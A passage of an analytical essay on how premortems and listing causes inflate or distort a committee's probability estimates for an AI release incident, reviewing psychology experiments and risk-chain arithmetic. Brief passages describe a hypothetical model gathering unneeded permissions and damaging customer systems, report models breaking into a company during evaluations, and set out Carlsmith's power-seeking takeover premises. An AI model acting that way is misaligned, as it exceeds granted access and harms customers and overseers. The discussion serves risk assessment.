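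Imagining an outcome, without explaining it, may be enough to make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming US presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In the second, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ. In both experiments, some students also explained the event they had imagined, which made no further difference.

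If the same is true of premortems, the release committee's estimate could start rising before anyone has written down a reason. The leader's announcement that the $10 million intrusion has happened might be enough to raise it, especially if the leader describes the lawsuits and dismissals as dramatically as EFCOG's facilitators do.

Just naming an outcome can make it seem more likely. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006), in *Inflation of Conditional Predictions*, gave 30 students pairs of words and asked what percentage of people would say the second word on hearing the first. The true average was 9.4%, but the students' average estimate was 49.6%. For pairs in which nobody had given the second word, they still estimated 8.4%. The committee's original question, "How likely is it that the release leads to the incident?", also names the incident. The committee's initial estimate of 2% may therefore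 already be slightly inflated.

The effect can also last. Hirt and Markman cite an experiment in which people were still more confident in theories a week after explaining them. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985) describes another, in which homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when later given the chance. A premortem may therefore still influence a committee's estimate several days later.

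### Two accounts of the effect

One explanation is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Suppose a committee member writes that a thief stole a contractor's password and used the account over a holiday weekend. Half an hour later, she has to estimate how likely that incident is. She has no frequency data, so she goes by how easily she can picture it. She can picture it easily because she has just written about it, but she doesn't allow for that and gives a higher number than she otherwise would.

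Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, emphasizes that people explaining an outcome temporarily assume it is true and then judge how well it accounts for the evidence. The committee member assumes the intrusion happened and reviews what she knows about the product. Customers share accounts, some never read the security guide, and last month's test produced an odd result that nobody followed up. Each of these facts fits the intrusion well, and she starts looking for more like them. When she drops the assumption, she still interprets the evidence the same way, and she hasn't asked how well the same facts fit a year without an incident.

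That omission can matter a great deal. Suppose customers share accounts in 90% of releases that lead to an incident and in 85% of those that don't. Because sharing is nearly as common without an incident as with one, learning that its own customers share accounts should raise the committee's estimate from 2% to only about 2.1%.

According to Koehler, any task that has people treat a hypothesis as true makes them more confident in it. A premortem explicitly asks people to assume that failure is certain. A leader who dropped that assumption would probably lose the longer, more specific explanations that seem to come with it.

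Both accounts can be partly right. Blyth (1981), in *The evidence and mechanisms employed in intuitive hypothesis testing*, had people judge someone's suitability for a job and tested whether a hypothesis affected which evidence they remembered or how they interpreted it. The hypothesis appeared to affect both. People were less likely to favor confirming evidence when they first reviewed everything they knew about the issue and then asked what each item implied for the hypothesis, but they still tended to interpret ambiguous evidence as supporting it.

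### When the story is hard to imagine

If people judge likelihood by how easily they can picture something, an outcome that is hard to picture should seem less likely after they try to picture it. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested this by having people imagine the symptoms of a disease. According to Big Think, people thought they were more likely to catch it only when the symptoms were easy to imagine, such as fatigue or aching muscles. The original paper's title indicates that imagining could also lower the perceived likelihood. Similarly, people who have to recall many of their own risky habits can rate their risk lower than people who recall only a few, because recalling many is hard.

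A vivid story about how an AI release could fail should therefore raise the committee's estimate, and a strained one may lower it, though nobody appears to have tested this prediction. The stolen password is an easy story to tell. It is harder to picture a model that misreads a long task, gathers permissions it doesn't need and damages several customers' systems through steps that each looked harmless. A member who spends ten minutes on that story and gets stuck halfway may decide that it couldn't happen.

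Getting stuck when trying to explain how a model could fail is weak evidence about the model, because it depends so much on who is trying. A former fraud investigator and a machine-learning engineer will find different failures easy to explain. News coverage also makes some failures easier to imagine, such as a model breaking into a real company, which has happened during evaluations at Anthropic and Meta. Those cases are evidence, so they justify some increase in the estimated risk, but a well-publicized type of break-in is easier to imagine than an equally common type that nobody reported.

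Tešić and Hahn mention that simplicity also makes people more likely to believe an explanation. People would then find the stolen password more believable than a failure that needs four things to go wrong at once. This preference is partly sound, since four conditions are harder to meet than one. But unfamiliar, complicated failures are among those a committee most hopes to find in a premortem, and they may raise its risk estimate the least, or even lower it.

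### Correction or inflation

The explanation effect is a problem for using premortems to correct overconfidence, because it raises the estimate whether the committee's 2% was too low or already right. Members could not tell from how the meeting felt whether the increase was a correction.

An experiment by Hirt and Markman gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. They asked baseball followers how likely the Montreal Expos were to win their division. The average answer was 46% among people who had explained nothing and 69% among people who had first explained an Expos win. The odds, meaning the chance of winning divided by the chance of not winning, rose from 0.85 to 2.19, a factor of about 2.6. The same factor would raise the committee's estimate from 2% to 5%, which is most of its rise to 6%, even if nobody had learned anything new. The 5% is only an illustration, because nobody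 has shown that the effect works this way for rare events.

A defender of premortems can reply that the committee learned that customers could switch off the logs, and that a newly noticed route to a failure is a good reason to raise an estimate. Blyth made a similar argument about research on firefighters, including experiments later published by Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) in *Perseverance of Social Theories*. The researchers showed people two case studies suggesting that risk-takers made either better or worse firefighters, and asked some of them to explain why. People went on believing in the relationship even after the researchers revealed that the cases were fictitious. Blyth thought this might be reasonable, because people could support either theory with real examples they remembered, and the researchers had discredited only the invented ones. He expected that people would have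 given up a theory linking firefighting to hair color.

Blyth is probably right that explaining brings out real knowledge, but that can't be its only effect. Hirt and Markman used similar firefighter materials in which the evidence favored neither theory. People who explained why risk-takers might do better estimated the correlation at 0.65, on a scale from −1 to 1. People who explained the opposite estimated it at −0.17, and a control group that explained nothing estimated it at 0.32. Both groups of explainers may have drawn on true memories, but their estimates moved in opposite directions from the control group's, so at most one group can have moved toward the truth. Each group had searched for evidence on one side and failed to allow for what it would have found on the other.

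To separate new information from the explanation effect, each committee member could list the routes to an incident they already know about before the premortem starts. During the premortem, some members will think of new routes, while others will only repeat those on their list. If new information raises estimates, the second group should stay close to 2%, at least until the members share their lists. If its estimates rise as much as the first group's, explaining the incident is probably the cause. The test isn't perfect, because someone can think harder about a familiar route and realize that it is more dangerous than it looked. It would also take many committees to give a clear answer.

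It is also useful to see whether the estimate falls when a route to failure turns out not to exist. If engineers find that customers can't switch off the logs after all, the estimate should fall by whatever that route had added, but the firefighter experiments suggest that it may not. A member who has written a persuasive account of an intrusion hidden by missing logs may remain worried and find other reasons for the higher number.

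### Explaining a second outcome

Hirt and Markman mainly wanted to learn how to undo the effect. In each of three studies, people explained either one outcome or two before giving their estimates.

In the first study, the one about firefighters, 307 students rated the relationship between risk-taking and success from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive). The control group averaged 8.2. Explaining only a negative relationship lowered the average to 5.9, and explaining only a positive one raised it to 10.1. The groups that explained two different relationships averaged between 8.2 and 8.9, and none differed significantly from the control group. For the second explanation, saying why risk-taking might have nothing to do with success worked just as well as explaining the opposite relationship.

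People who explained both a positive relationship and no relationship gave ratings no higher than those who explained both a negative relationship and no relationship, so they were not simply averaging their two explanations. A committee that explains both an incident and a year without one might not end up halfway between the two.

In the second study, 548 students read about two fictional high school football teams, Norwood and Medway, that were about to play each other. As expected, students who explained a convincing win by one team leaned toward that team in their predictions. Surprisingly, this bias disappeared when students explained both a convincing win and a close win by the same team, even though they still remembered more of the facts that favored that team. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the availability account, in which people base their estimate on whatever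 facts come to mind. It fits Koehler's account better, since explaining a second outcome forces people to drop the assumption they made to explain the first.

In the third study, Hirt and Markman paid 115 people who followed baseball $5 each to read about the seven teams in the division, then asked most of them to explain an Expos win. Some then explained a win by another team.

| What people explained | Average chance given to an Expos win |
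|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| Expos | 69% |
| Expos, then the St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| Expos, then the Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| Expos, then a team of their own choice | 45% |
| Expos, then the Florida Marlins | 64% |

Almost everyone expected the Marlins, a new team, to finish last. Explaining how they might win did not remove the bias, presumably because the explanation was so unconvincing that the Expos still looked like the obvious choice. Litchfield and Fan (2007), in *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, cite a later replication of this result, so the second outcome probably needs to be plausible for explaining it to remove the bias.

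People who explained a Cardinals win did not move the Cardinals up significantly in their predicted standings, but they did move up the Philadelphia Phillies, who were leading the division at the time and went on to win it. Explaining a second plausible outcome seems to have made people consider other outcomes too. People who had explained only an Expos win ranked the Phillies lower than the Cardinals group did, although the more knowledgeable ones knew the Phillies were in first place.

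Expertise also weakened the effect. Among people who explained only an Expos win, those who knew more about baseball gave the Expos lower chances (a correlation of −0.41). An experienced security engineer may therefore be less affected than Hirt and Markman's students, though general knowledge of baseball is not much like knowledge of a model the public hasn't used yet.

Other researchers have had less success with second explanations. Litchfield and Fan report that in a 1982 experiment by Anderson, a second explanation reduced the bias significantly, but people still preferred whichever relationship they had explained first. Koriat and colleagues tried several ways of making students consider alternative answers in their word task, but the inflated estimates were hard to reduce, possibly because the students named the alternatives rather than explaining them. On this evidence, a leader who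 only mentions that a deployment might go well probably won't do much to correct a committee's estimates.

### Pairing the premortem with a quiet year

The obvious second outcome for the committee to explain is a release without an incident. After the premortem, the leader could say: "It is twelve months from now. We released the model and the incident did not happen. Write down every reason you can think of." Members would again write alone, then return to the original question and give a probability.

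The explanations should be as specific as the ones in the premortem. "Nobody tried to misuse the model" is as implausible as the Marlins winning the division. A more plausible explanation is that attackers tried but found cheaper tools elsewhere, or that customers required approval for the commands that mattered. Members could also describe an intrusion that the monitoring caught after $200,000 of damage. That resembles the close win in the football study, in which people explained a milder version of the same result. Listing eleven routes to one $10 million incident doesn't clearly have the same effect, because every route assumes the same outcome.

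In Keysor and colleagues' experiment, imagining success did little to raise students' confidence, but those students had not done a premortem first. The paired exercise includes the quiet year to stop participants from assuming that the incident happened, and it can do this without making them especially hopeful.

The order in which people consider the two outcomes may matter. Koriat and colleagues describe a 1984 study by Hoch in which people gave reasons why a future event might and might not happen, and whichever side they considered first influenced them more. Hirt and Markman, however, found no effect of order. The leader could easily have half the committee start by imagining a year without a failure, then compare the two halves to get some idea of whether the order influenced the result.

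Hirt and Markman say a second explanation removed the bias because people's answers returned to those of the control group, which could itself be wrong. If the committee's original 2% estimate was too low, a paired exercise could return it to that same overconfident figure, though the committee would still have the premortem's list of risks. If the estimate settled at 4% after both explanations, the committee would have a better reason to trust the increase than if it had stopped at 6% after the premortem. It could then ask members which new facts had persuaded them.

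Having two good explanations can also make people feel that they know enough. Litchfield and Fan asked people to explain why employees at a fictional burger chain kept stealing food. Writing more than one explanation made people more willing to delay acting and look for information, but there were also signs that having several good explanations made more data seem unnecessary. A committee with equally convincing stories of the intrusion and the quiet year might consider the matter settled before anyone has found out whether customers can switch off the logs.

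## Listing separate causes of failure and combining their probabilities

The release committee's premortem produced a list of eleven routes to a $10 million intrusion. An obvious next step is to estimate the probability of each route and combine the estimates into a total. Psychologists use the term "unpacking" for replacing one broad event with the specific ways it could happen. The total often differs from a direct estimate of the intrusion's probability, and whether it is higher or lower depends on how the committee words the list and combines the numbers.

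### Why the parts add up to more than the whole

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed the best-known account of unpacking in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. "An intrusion" and "an intrusion through a stolen account, a tricked model or any other route" describe the same thing, but a person may find the second more likely. Each description has some support, written *s*, which is the strength of the evidence the person sees for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is A's share of the total support:

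P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The theory also assumes that listing the ways an event could happen never lowers its support. If A covers two cases, A₁ and A₂, which can't both happen, then:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

The first step is that a list has at least as much support as the single word it replaces. A list can remind people of cases they had forgotten and draws attention to cases they already knew about. The second is that support can grow again when people judge each case separately.

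Suppose a committee member starts with 2 units of support for an intrusion and 98 for a year without one, which gives an estimate of 2%. Listing the ways an intrusion could happen raises its support to 6. Nobody has listed the ways a year could pass without one, so that support stays at 98. The estimate rises to 6/104, or about 5.8%, even though the member may have learned nothing new about the product.

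The chances of failure and success still add up to 1 (6/104 plus 98/104), so according to the theory, asking about failure instead of success should make no difference by itself. The estimate depends on how much detail is given for each outcome. If the committee also lists ways to have a quiet year, and this triples the support for one from 98 to 294, the estimated chance of failure goes back to 6/300, or 2%. This is another reason, besides countering the explanation effect, to follow a premortem with an explanation of a year without an incident.

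In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested these predictions on doctors and medical students. In one experiment, 59 hospital doctors at Stanford read about a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", while the other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions. On the short list, "none of the above" received an average of 50%. On the long list, the same possibilities, now split between the three added conditions and "none of the above", received 69% in total, and gastroenteritis received 16%, compared with 31% on the short list.

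The second experiment is closer to what the committee is doing. In it, 52 experienced doctors in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man admitted with a heart attack, and each doctor estimated the chance of only one outcome.

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
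| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of the four outcomes has to happen, so their probabilities should total 100%, but the average estimates totaled 164%. All four averages were also higher than the frequencies in the medical literature, so the extra 64 points did not correct an earlier underestimate. If the committee has a different member assess each route, it is following much the same procedure.

Redelmeier and colleagues gave the same case to 149 medical students and asked half to estimate the chance of survival and half the chance of death in hospital. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, close to the 100% the theory predicts. But *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, by Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, reports conditions under which people's answers add up to less than 100%. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues,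 found totals both above and below 100% for pairs of opposite outcomes. A committee therefore can't rely on its members' answers to the two wordings adding up to 100%.

Unpacking can change decisions too. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 students whether they would order a brain scan for a woman with a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% said yes. When the description of the same patient also named four more serious conditions, 32% did.

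### When a list makes failure seem less likely

*Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that listing examples can lower a probability estimate. Support theory allows a list to raise an estimate or leave it unchanged, but not to lower it. The study compared questions such as how likely a businessman is to do business with "a European country" and with "England, France, or some other European country". People's estimates didn't change when the examples were typical, but fell when they were atypical.

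In an earlier experiment, some of the same researchers asked 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States to judge the likelihood of various events (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001, *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*). One case described Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, and asked how likely it was that she hates some types of pets. Other versions named a typical example ("tarantulas or some other types of pets") or an untypical one ("horses or some other types of pets"). Across all the cases, the average answer was 56.2% with no example, 57.3% with a typical one and 44.6% with an untypical one. Mentioning horses can't make the event less likely, because "some types of pets" already included them.

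Hadjichristidis and colleagues think that people asked about a broad category consider only its typical members. Naming tarantulas therefore adds nothing, because people had already thought of something similar. Naming horses brings in a weak case, and people seem to average it with the stronger ones when they should add it. Having the weak case in mind was not enough to produce this effect, since students who memorized a word list containing it before answering gave an average of 55.0%.

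Redden and Frederick (2011) suggest another reason in *Unpacking Unpacking*. In their six studies, unpacking an event often made it seem less likely, especially when people could already think of the details easily. A longer description is harder to take in, and people treat that difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely.

For the committee, this means that "we listed the causes" can describe two procedures with different results. In one, members give a single number for "an intrusion through a stolen account, a model that slowly gathers permissions it doesn't need, or any other route". The strange second route could pull that number down. In the other, they give each route its own number and add them up. A strange route then can't lower the total unless it leads them to cut the other numbers, and even a dismissive 0.1% raises it slightly. (The students were giving estimates of around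 50%, so it is anyone's guess how large either effect is when the starting point is 2%.)

### Branches missing from the tree

Short lists of causes have their own problem, so the doctors' inflated totals are not necessarily a reason to avoid listing causes at all. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein demonstrated this problem in *Fault Trees* (1978), using a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment in more detail.

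The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. People imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start and divided them among the branches. Some saw the full tree, while others saw one with three of the named branches removed. Anyone who noticed that branches were missing should have counted the trips they would have covered under "all other problems".

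| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | "Other" should have been | "Other" was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The third column is based on the answers of people who saw the full tree, not on garage records, so it measures the consistency of the estimates, not their accuracy. Even so, the second group of students did not notice that the battery had been left out, although the full-tree group considered it the most common cause.

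The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh. Mechanics who saw the full tree gave 6.0% to "other", so those who saw the shortened tree made about 40% of the necessary increase, compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree. But there were few mechanics, and they still failed to account for more than half of the missing problems.

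In these experiments, people divided failures that had already happened among possible causes, but the committee wants to know how likely a failure is. In a second study that addressed this question, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. A committee that lists only four routes may therefore set its overall estimate too low, and the "anything else" line on the form probably won't make up the difference.

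The 1978 study also found that a branch seemed more important when the researchers split it in two. An engineer worried about stolen accounts could split one line into three (phishing, reused passwords and bribed contractors) and end up giving the same thefts a larger share of the total.

### Political experts and their scenarios

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent years collecting forecasts from political experts, tried something close to unpacking when he had experts work through scenarios for how various outcomes might come about. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes then added up to more than 1. According to the economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2006), thinking more openly made the experts less accurate because they raised their probabilities for events that did not occur.

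Tetlock classed experts as "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, or "foxes", who draw on many. Foxes who specialized in the topic at hand made the largest errors. Hedgehogs made smaller ones because they dismissed the odder scenarios. This complicates choosing a release committee, since a flexible thinker who knows the product well seems like the ideal member.

Raising the probability of a surprising event will always look bad if the event doesn't happen. If Tetlock had picked cases in which the surprise did occur, the same openness might have looked like foresight. But totals above 1 are a mistake whatever happens, because at least one of the probabilities must be too high. The person giving them could have found the error by adding them up.

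The fault-tree experiment is a good reason to list causes, but Tetlock's exercises suggest distrusting the resulting numbers. Support theory is consistent with both results, because in each case people gave weight to the possibilities they were prompted to consider. Neither result shows what the correct probability is. The same committee could estimate the risk too low from a short list of causes and too high from a long list of vivid ones.

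One precaution is to make the estimates add up to a fixed total, as in the fault-tree experiment. Each member could imagine 1,000 releases like this one and divide them among the eleven routes, "anything else" and "no incident", putting each incident under whichever route led to it first. A member who wants to assign more releases to stolen accounts then has to take them from another category, which could be "no incident". The long list can still lead members to overestimate the chance of an incident, because twelve of the thirteen categories describe one.

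### From a list to a total

Members usually find it easier to give each route its own percentage, and somebody then has to combine the percentages. How to do this depends on whether the routes tend to occur together. If *n* causes have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance that at least one of them happens has a floor and a ceiling:

largest *p* ≤ P(at least one) ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ (or 1, if the sum is greater)

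The total reaches the floor when the less likely causes happen only in years when the likeliest one also does. It reaches the ceiling when no two causes ever happen in the same year. If the causes are independent, so that one happening makes the others neither more nor less likely, the total lies in between:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

Suppose the committee gives 0.5% to each of its eleven routes and another 0.5% to "anything else". The total probability is then between 0.5% and 6%. If the routes are independent, it is about 5.8%, which is close to the sum because the individual probabilities are so small. The committee's 6% is therefore the upper limit, and it would be too high if several routes shared a cause. For example, customers who switch off their logs may be the same careless customers who reuse passwords.

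The range is much wider when the probabilities are larger. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, meant something like more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If organizations and governments took no new measures against AI risks, the experts on average gave a catastrophic outcome at least a 10% chance for 18 of the 24 risks.

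Two experts could agree on every number in the survey and still disagree about whether a catastrophe is unlikely or probable, because the chance of at least one depends on how the risks are related. The survey therefore doesn't show that the experts think a catastrophe is almost certain, though a reader could easily conclude that it does. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the 18 risks has a probability of exactly 10%, and ignore the other six. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 10% if all 18 always occur together, and 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, if they are independent. It could be as high as 100%, since the probabilities add up to 180%.

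In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues warn against the alarming reading because they did not assess this joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. Their categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" (21.5%) and "weapons and cyberattacks" (21.0%). "Competitive dynamics" (16.6%) refers to companies or states racing one another, which would presumably cause harm through some of the other risks on the list. Correlation and overlap would both bring the total below 85%. The lower bound is 21.5%, the estimate for dangerous capabilities alone, rather than 10%. Even that is approximate, since between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk and the averages come from different groups of people.

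The study can't show whether dividing AI risk into 24 parts made the experts more pessimistic, because it had no comparison group that answered a single question, such as "How likely is it that AI causes at least one catastrophe by 2030?" There is some reason to suspect it did. The experts rated only their own specialties, where, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, they may be especially worried, and Tetlock's scenarios affected specialists most. But the comparison with Tetlock's work is loose, because these experts rated risks from an existing list rather than writing stories about them.

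A future survey could randomly assign some experts to the single question. If their average were 5%, well below the highest figure for any single risk, one set of answers would clearly be flawed. An average of 40% would be harder to interpret, because it would be consistent with the 24 separate estimates under some assumption about how the risks are related.

### Chains of required steps

Some failures need several things to happen. In the case of the model that gathers permissions it doesn't need, a customer has to give it broad access, the model has to go beyond its instructions, the monitoring has to miss it, and the damage has to reach $10 million. The committee multiplies the probabilities of these steps, as some AI risk models do, so the result is lower than the probability of any single step. If six steps each have a probability of 80%, the probability of the whole chain is 0.8⁶, or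 about 26%, which may surprise someone who agreed that each step was likely.

The multiplication is correct if every step is necessary and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. People often forget the second condition. *Facts vs. Fears* mentions the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables were not kept apart. If an analyst had given each system a 1% chance of failing and multiplied, the chance of losing all five would have been one in ten billion. But once a fire had disabled four of them through their cables, the chance of losing the fifth was far higher than 1%.

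The best-known chain in the debate about AI risk is from April 2021. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the case for an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would do for them.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
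3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that have a high impact, such as more than $1 trillion in damage.
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith made each premise conditional on the ones before it, which avoids the mistake in the cooling example. Multiplying the probabilities gave about 5%. By May 2022, he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

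In a chain this long, small changes in the probability of each step have a large effect on the result. Raising each of six steps from about 61% to about 68% doubles the estimated risk from 5% to 10%. Few people can tell by introspection whether they believe something at 61% or 68%.

Adding premises can also lower the total without any new reason for optimism. If someone splits an 80% premise into two halves, each half needs a probability of about 89% to leave the total unchanged. A cautious person who gives each half 80%, because that feels sensible for something likely, has reduced the premise to 64%. Twelve steps at 80% each multiply to about 7%. Carlsmith knew that arguments with many steps could mislead, and included an appendix on the problem.

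A chain also leaves out other ways the same outcome could happen. Carlsmith notes that his premises cover one specific worry about AI among others, so his 5% is not an estimate of the total risk. Similarly, if the model could cause a $10 million intrusion without broad access, the committee's four-step chain underestimates the risk of such an intrusion even if every number in it is right.

The committee can partly choose whether to write a list or a chain. It could name six steps that an attacker must complete, give each an 80% chance of success, and get a 26% risk. Or it could name six safeguards that must all hold, give each an 80% chance of holding, and get a 26% chance of a year without a failure, which is a 74% risk. The second calculation is the same as listing six independent causes of failure at 20% each. The committee should try both before settling on a number and, if the totals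 are far apart, check the individual steps and safeguards to find out why.

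## Whether failure-framed estimates are more accurate

Imagining a failure and listing its causes can each raise a committee's estimate, but the increase doesn't show that the new estimate is more accurate. A few studies have compared people's probability estimates with actual outcomes, both with and without having them consider why they might be wrong. Considering these reasons sometimes helped people answering trivia questions, but it did not help lawyers predicting the outcomes of their own cases.

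### What a higher estimate does to the score

When the release committee raised its estimate of the $10 million intrusion from 2% to 6%, it could improve its average Brier score only if the real frequency, *p*, is above 4%. The score changes by:

(0.06 − *p*)² − (0.02 − *p*)² = 0.0032 − 0.08*p*

A negative result means an improvement. If *p* is 5%, the score improves by 0.0008, but if *p* is 1%, it worsens by 0.0024, three times as much.

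A premortem can therefore bring half of a committee's estimates closer to the truth and still worsen its overall score. Suppose the committee rates many releases at 2%, when half have a 5% risk and half have a 1% risk. If a premortem raises every estimate to 6%, the estimates for the riskier half become more accurate, but the rest become less accurate. The average risk is 3%, below the break-even point, so the overall score gets worse.

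The committee would do better if the premortem raised its estimates only for the dangerous releases, but simple inflation raises them all. Going from 2% to 6% multiplies the estimated odds of an incident by about 3.1. If a premortem multiplied the odds for every release by that factor, releases rated at 0.5%, 2% and 10% would end up at about 1.5%, 6% and 26%. Their order would stay the same, so the committee's discrimination would be unchanged.

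A premortem that multiplies all the odds by the same factor might improve calibration, if the original estimates were all too low by about that factor. But forecasters could apply the same correction without a premortem. To be worth holding, a premortem should raise estimates more for the releases that later go wrong than for the ones that don't.

### Lawyers who predicted their own cases

The closest thing to a test on experts is a study of American lawyers. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked lawyers in 44 states to choose a case they expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months. Each lawyer named the minimum outcome that would count as a win and estimated the probability of achieving at least that. Some first gave reasons why they might fall short. Once the cases were over, the researchers interviewed the lawyers again and compared 481 predictions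 with the results.

Average confidence was 64.3% both among the 212 lawyers in the group that gave reasons first and among the 269 in the other group. Overall, the lawyers achieved their goals in only about 57% of cases. In both groups, those who put their chances above 60% were clearly overconfident.

This study was reasonably large, so a small sample probably doesn't explain why it found no effect. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in average confidence runs from about four percentage points lower to four points higher. The lawyers' confidence needed to fall by about seven points to match their results. Giving reasons might have lowered it slightly, but probably not by enough to correct it.

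The two groups did differ among lawyers who put their chances below 45%. Those who had not given reasons were far too pessimistic, while those who had were well calibrated. This is odd, because thinking about failure should make a pessimist's estimate even lower. Only 65 lawyers gave estimates this low, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Perhaps asking the lawyers for reasons had so little effect because lawyers routinely look for weaknesses in their cases, and they may already have taken the obvious ones into account. The same could be true of release committee members who have just spent weeks reading security tests.

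The exercise was also fairly mild. About 42% of the lawyers who gave reasons gave only one, and 18 lawyers in the reasons group declined to give any. Nobody told the lawyers to assume they had lost. In Veinott and colleagues' experiment, students who listed only the drawbacks of a plan lost about half as much confidence as those who did a premortem. A premortem might have affected the lawyers more, though it could also have made some too pessimistic.

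The lawyers' reasons closely resemble the excuses that Gandhi and colleagues found in premortems. About a quarter of the lawyers' first reasons were about the judge or jury, while only 3% were about the skill, preparation or experience of the lawyers on either side.

The study has other weaknesses. Of the 859 lawyers who completed the first interview, only 56% were in the final sample, mostly because trials had been postponed beyond the end of the study. Delayed cases may be harder to predict than those that finished on time. Lawyers can also influence a case after making a prediction, so a lawyer who spots a weakness in the case might fix it and win. Finally, the lawyers' predictions averaged 64%, so the results may not apply to a committee's estimate of 2%.

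Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues found that lawyers with more than ten years of experience were no better calibrated than the rest, so seniority is a poor substitute for checking someone's record. The lawyers also overstated their past success. They reported achieving their goals 66% of the time, but the figure was 57% when the researchers compared the outcomes with the original goals. Judged by their own memories, the lawyers had been slightly underconfident. A release committee should therefore write down exactly what counts as the incident before the release, including how to add up the victims' losses.

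### When contrary reasons help

The lawyers' exercise came from an older experiment in which it had worked. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave 73 volunteers two-choice general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. They chose an answer and gave a probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. The volunteers answered ten questions in the normal way, then ten more after writing down all the reasons they could find for and against each answer.

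Writing the reasons made participants much better calibrated. They also answered more questions correctly, 69.7% after writing reasons and 62.9% without (Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, 2015, *Known Unknowns*).

In a second experiment, 200 volunteers chose an answer, then wrote down one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each before giving a probability. Only writing a reason against the answer significantly improved calibration. Writing a reason in favor made no difference, probably because people think of such reasons anyway.

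Writing one reason for and one reason against didn't clearly help, which is more surprising. Koriat and colleagues noticed that the reason against was often just a qualification of the reason in favor, such as "I remember reading about the Sabines in a Roman history" followed by "but I may be misremembering". A committee that follows its premortem with an explanation of a quiet year could make the same mistake by describing the quiet year only as one in which the imagined intrusion failed. To avoid this, the members would need to explain the quiet year separately from the intrusion.

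People also found it hard to argue against their own answers. The researchers dropped 11 of the 66 people in the contrary-reason group because they wrote only or mostly reasons in favor of their answers, though including them did not change the conclusion. A leader who asks for reasons why a release might fail should check that the members have written some.

These results give premortems only limited support. A failure-framed question prompts people who expect success to consider reasons they might be wrong. People who already think an incident is likely would instead need to consider reasons to expect a year without one, and imagining a failure will only reinforce their belief. The volunteers were also already overconfident, so almost anything that made them less sure would have improved their calibration. The rise in correct answers is better evidence that they were thinking more clearly,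 but it came from the first experiment, in which people considered both answers before choosing.

#### Reasons against or missing information

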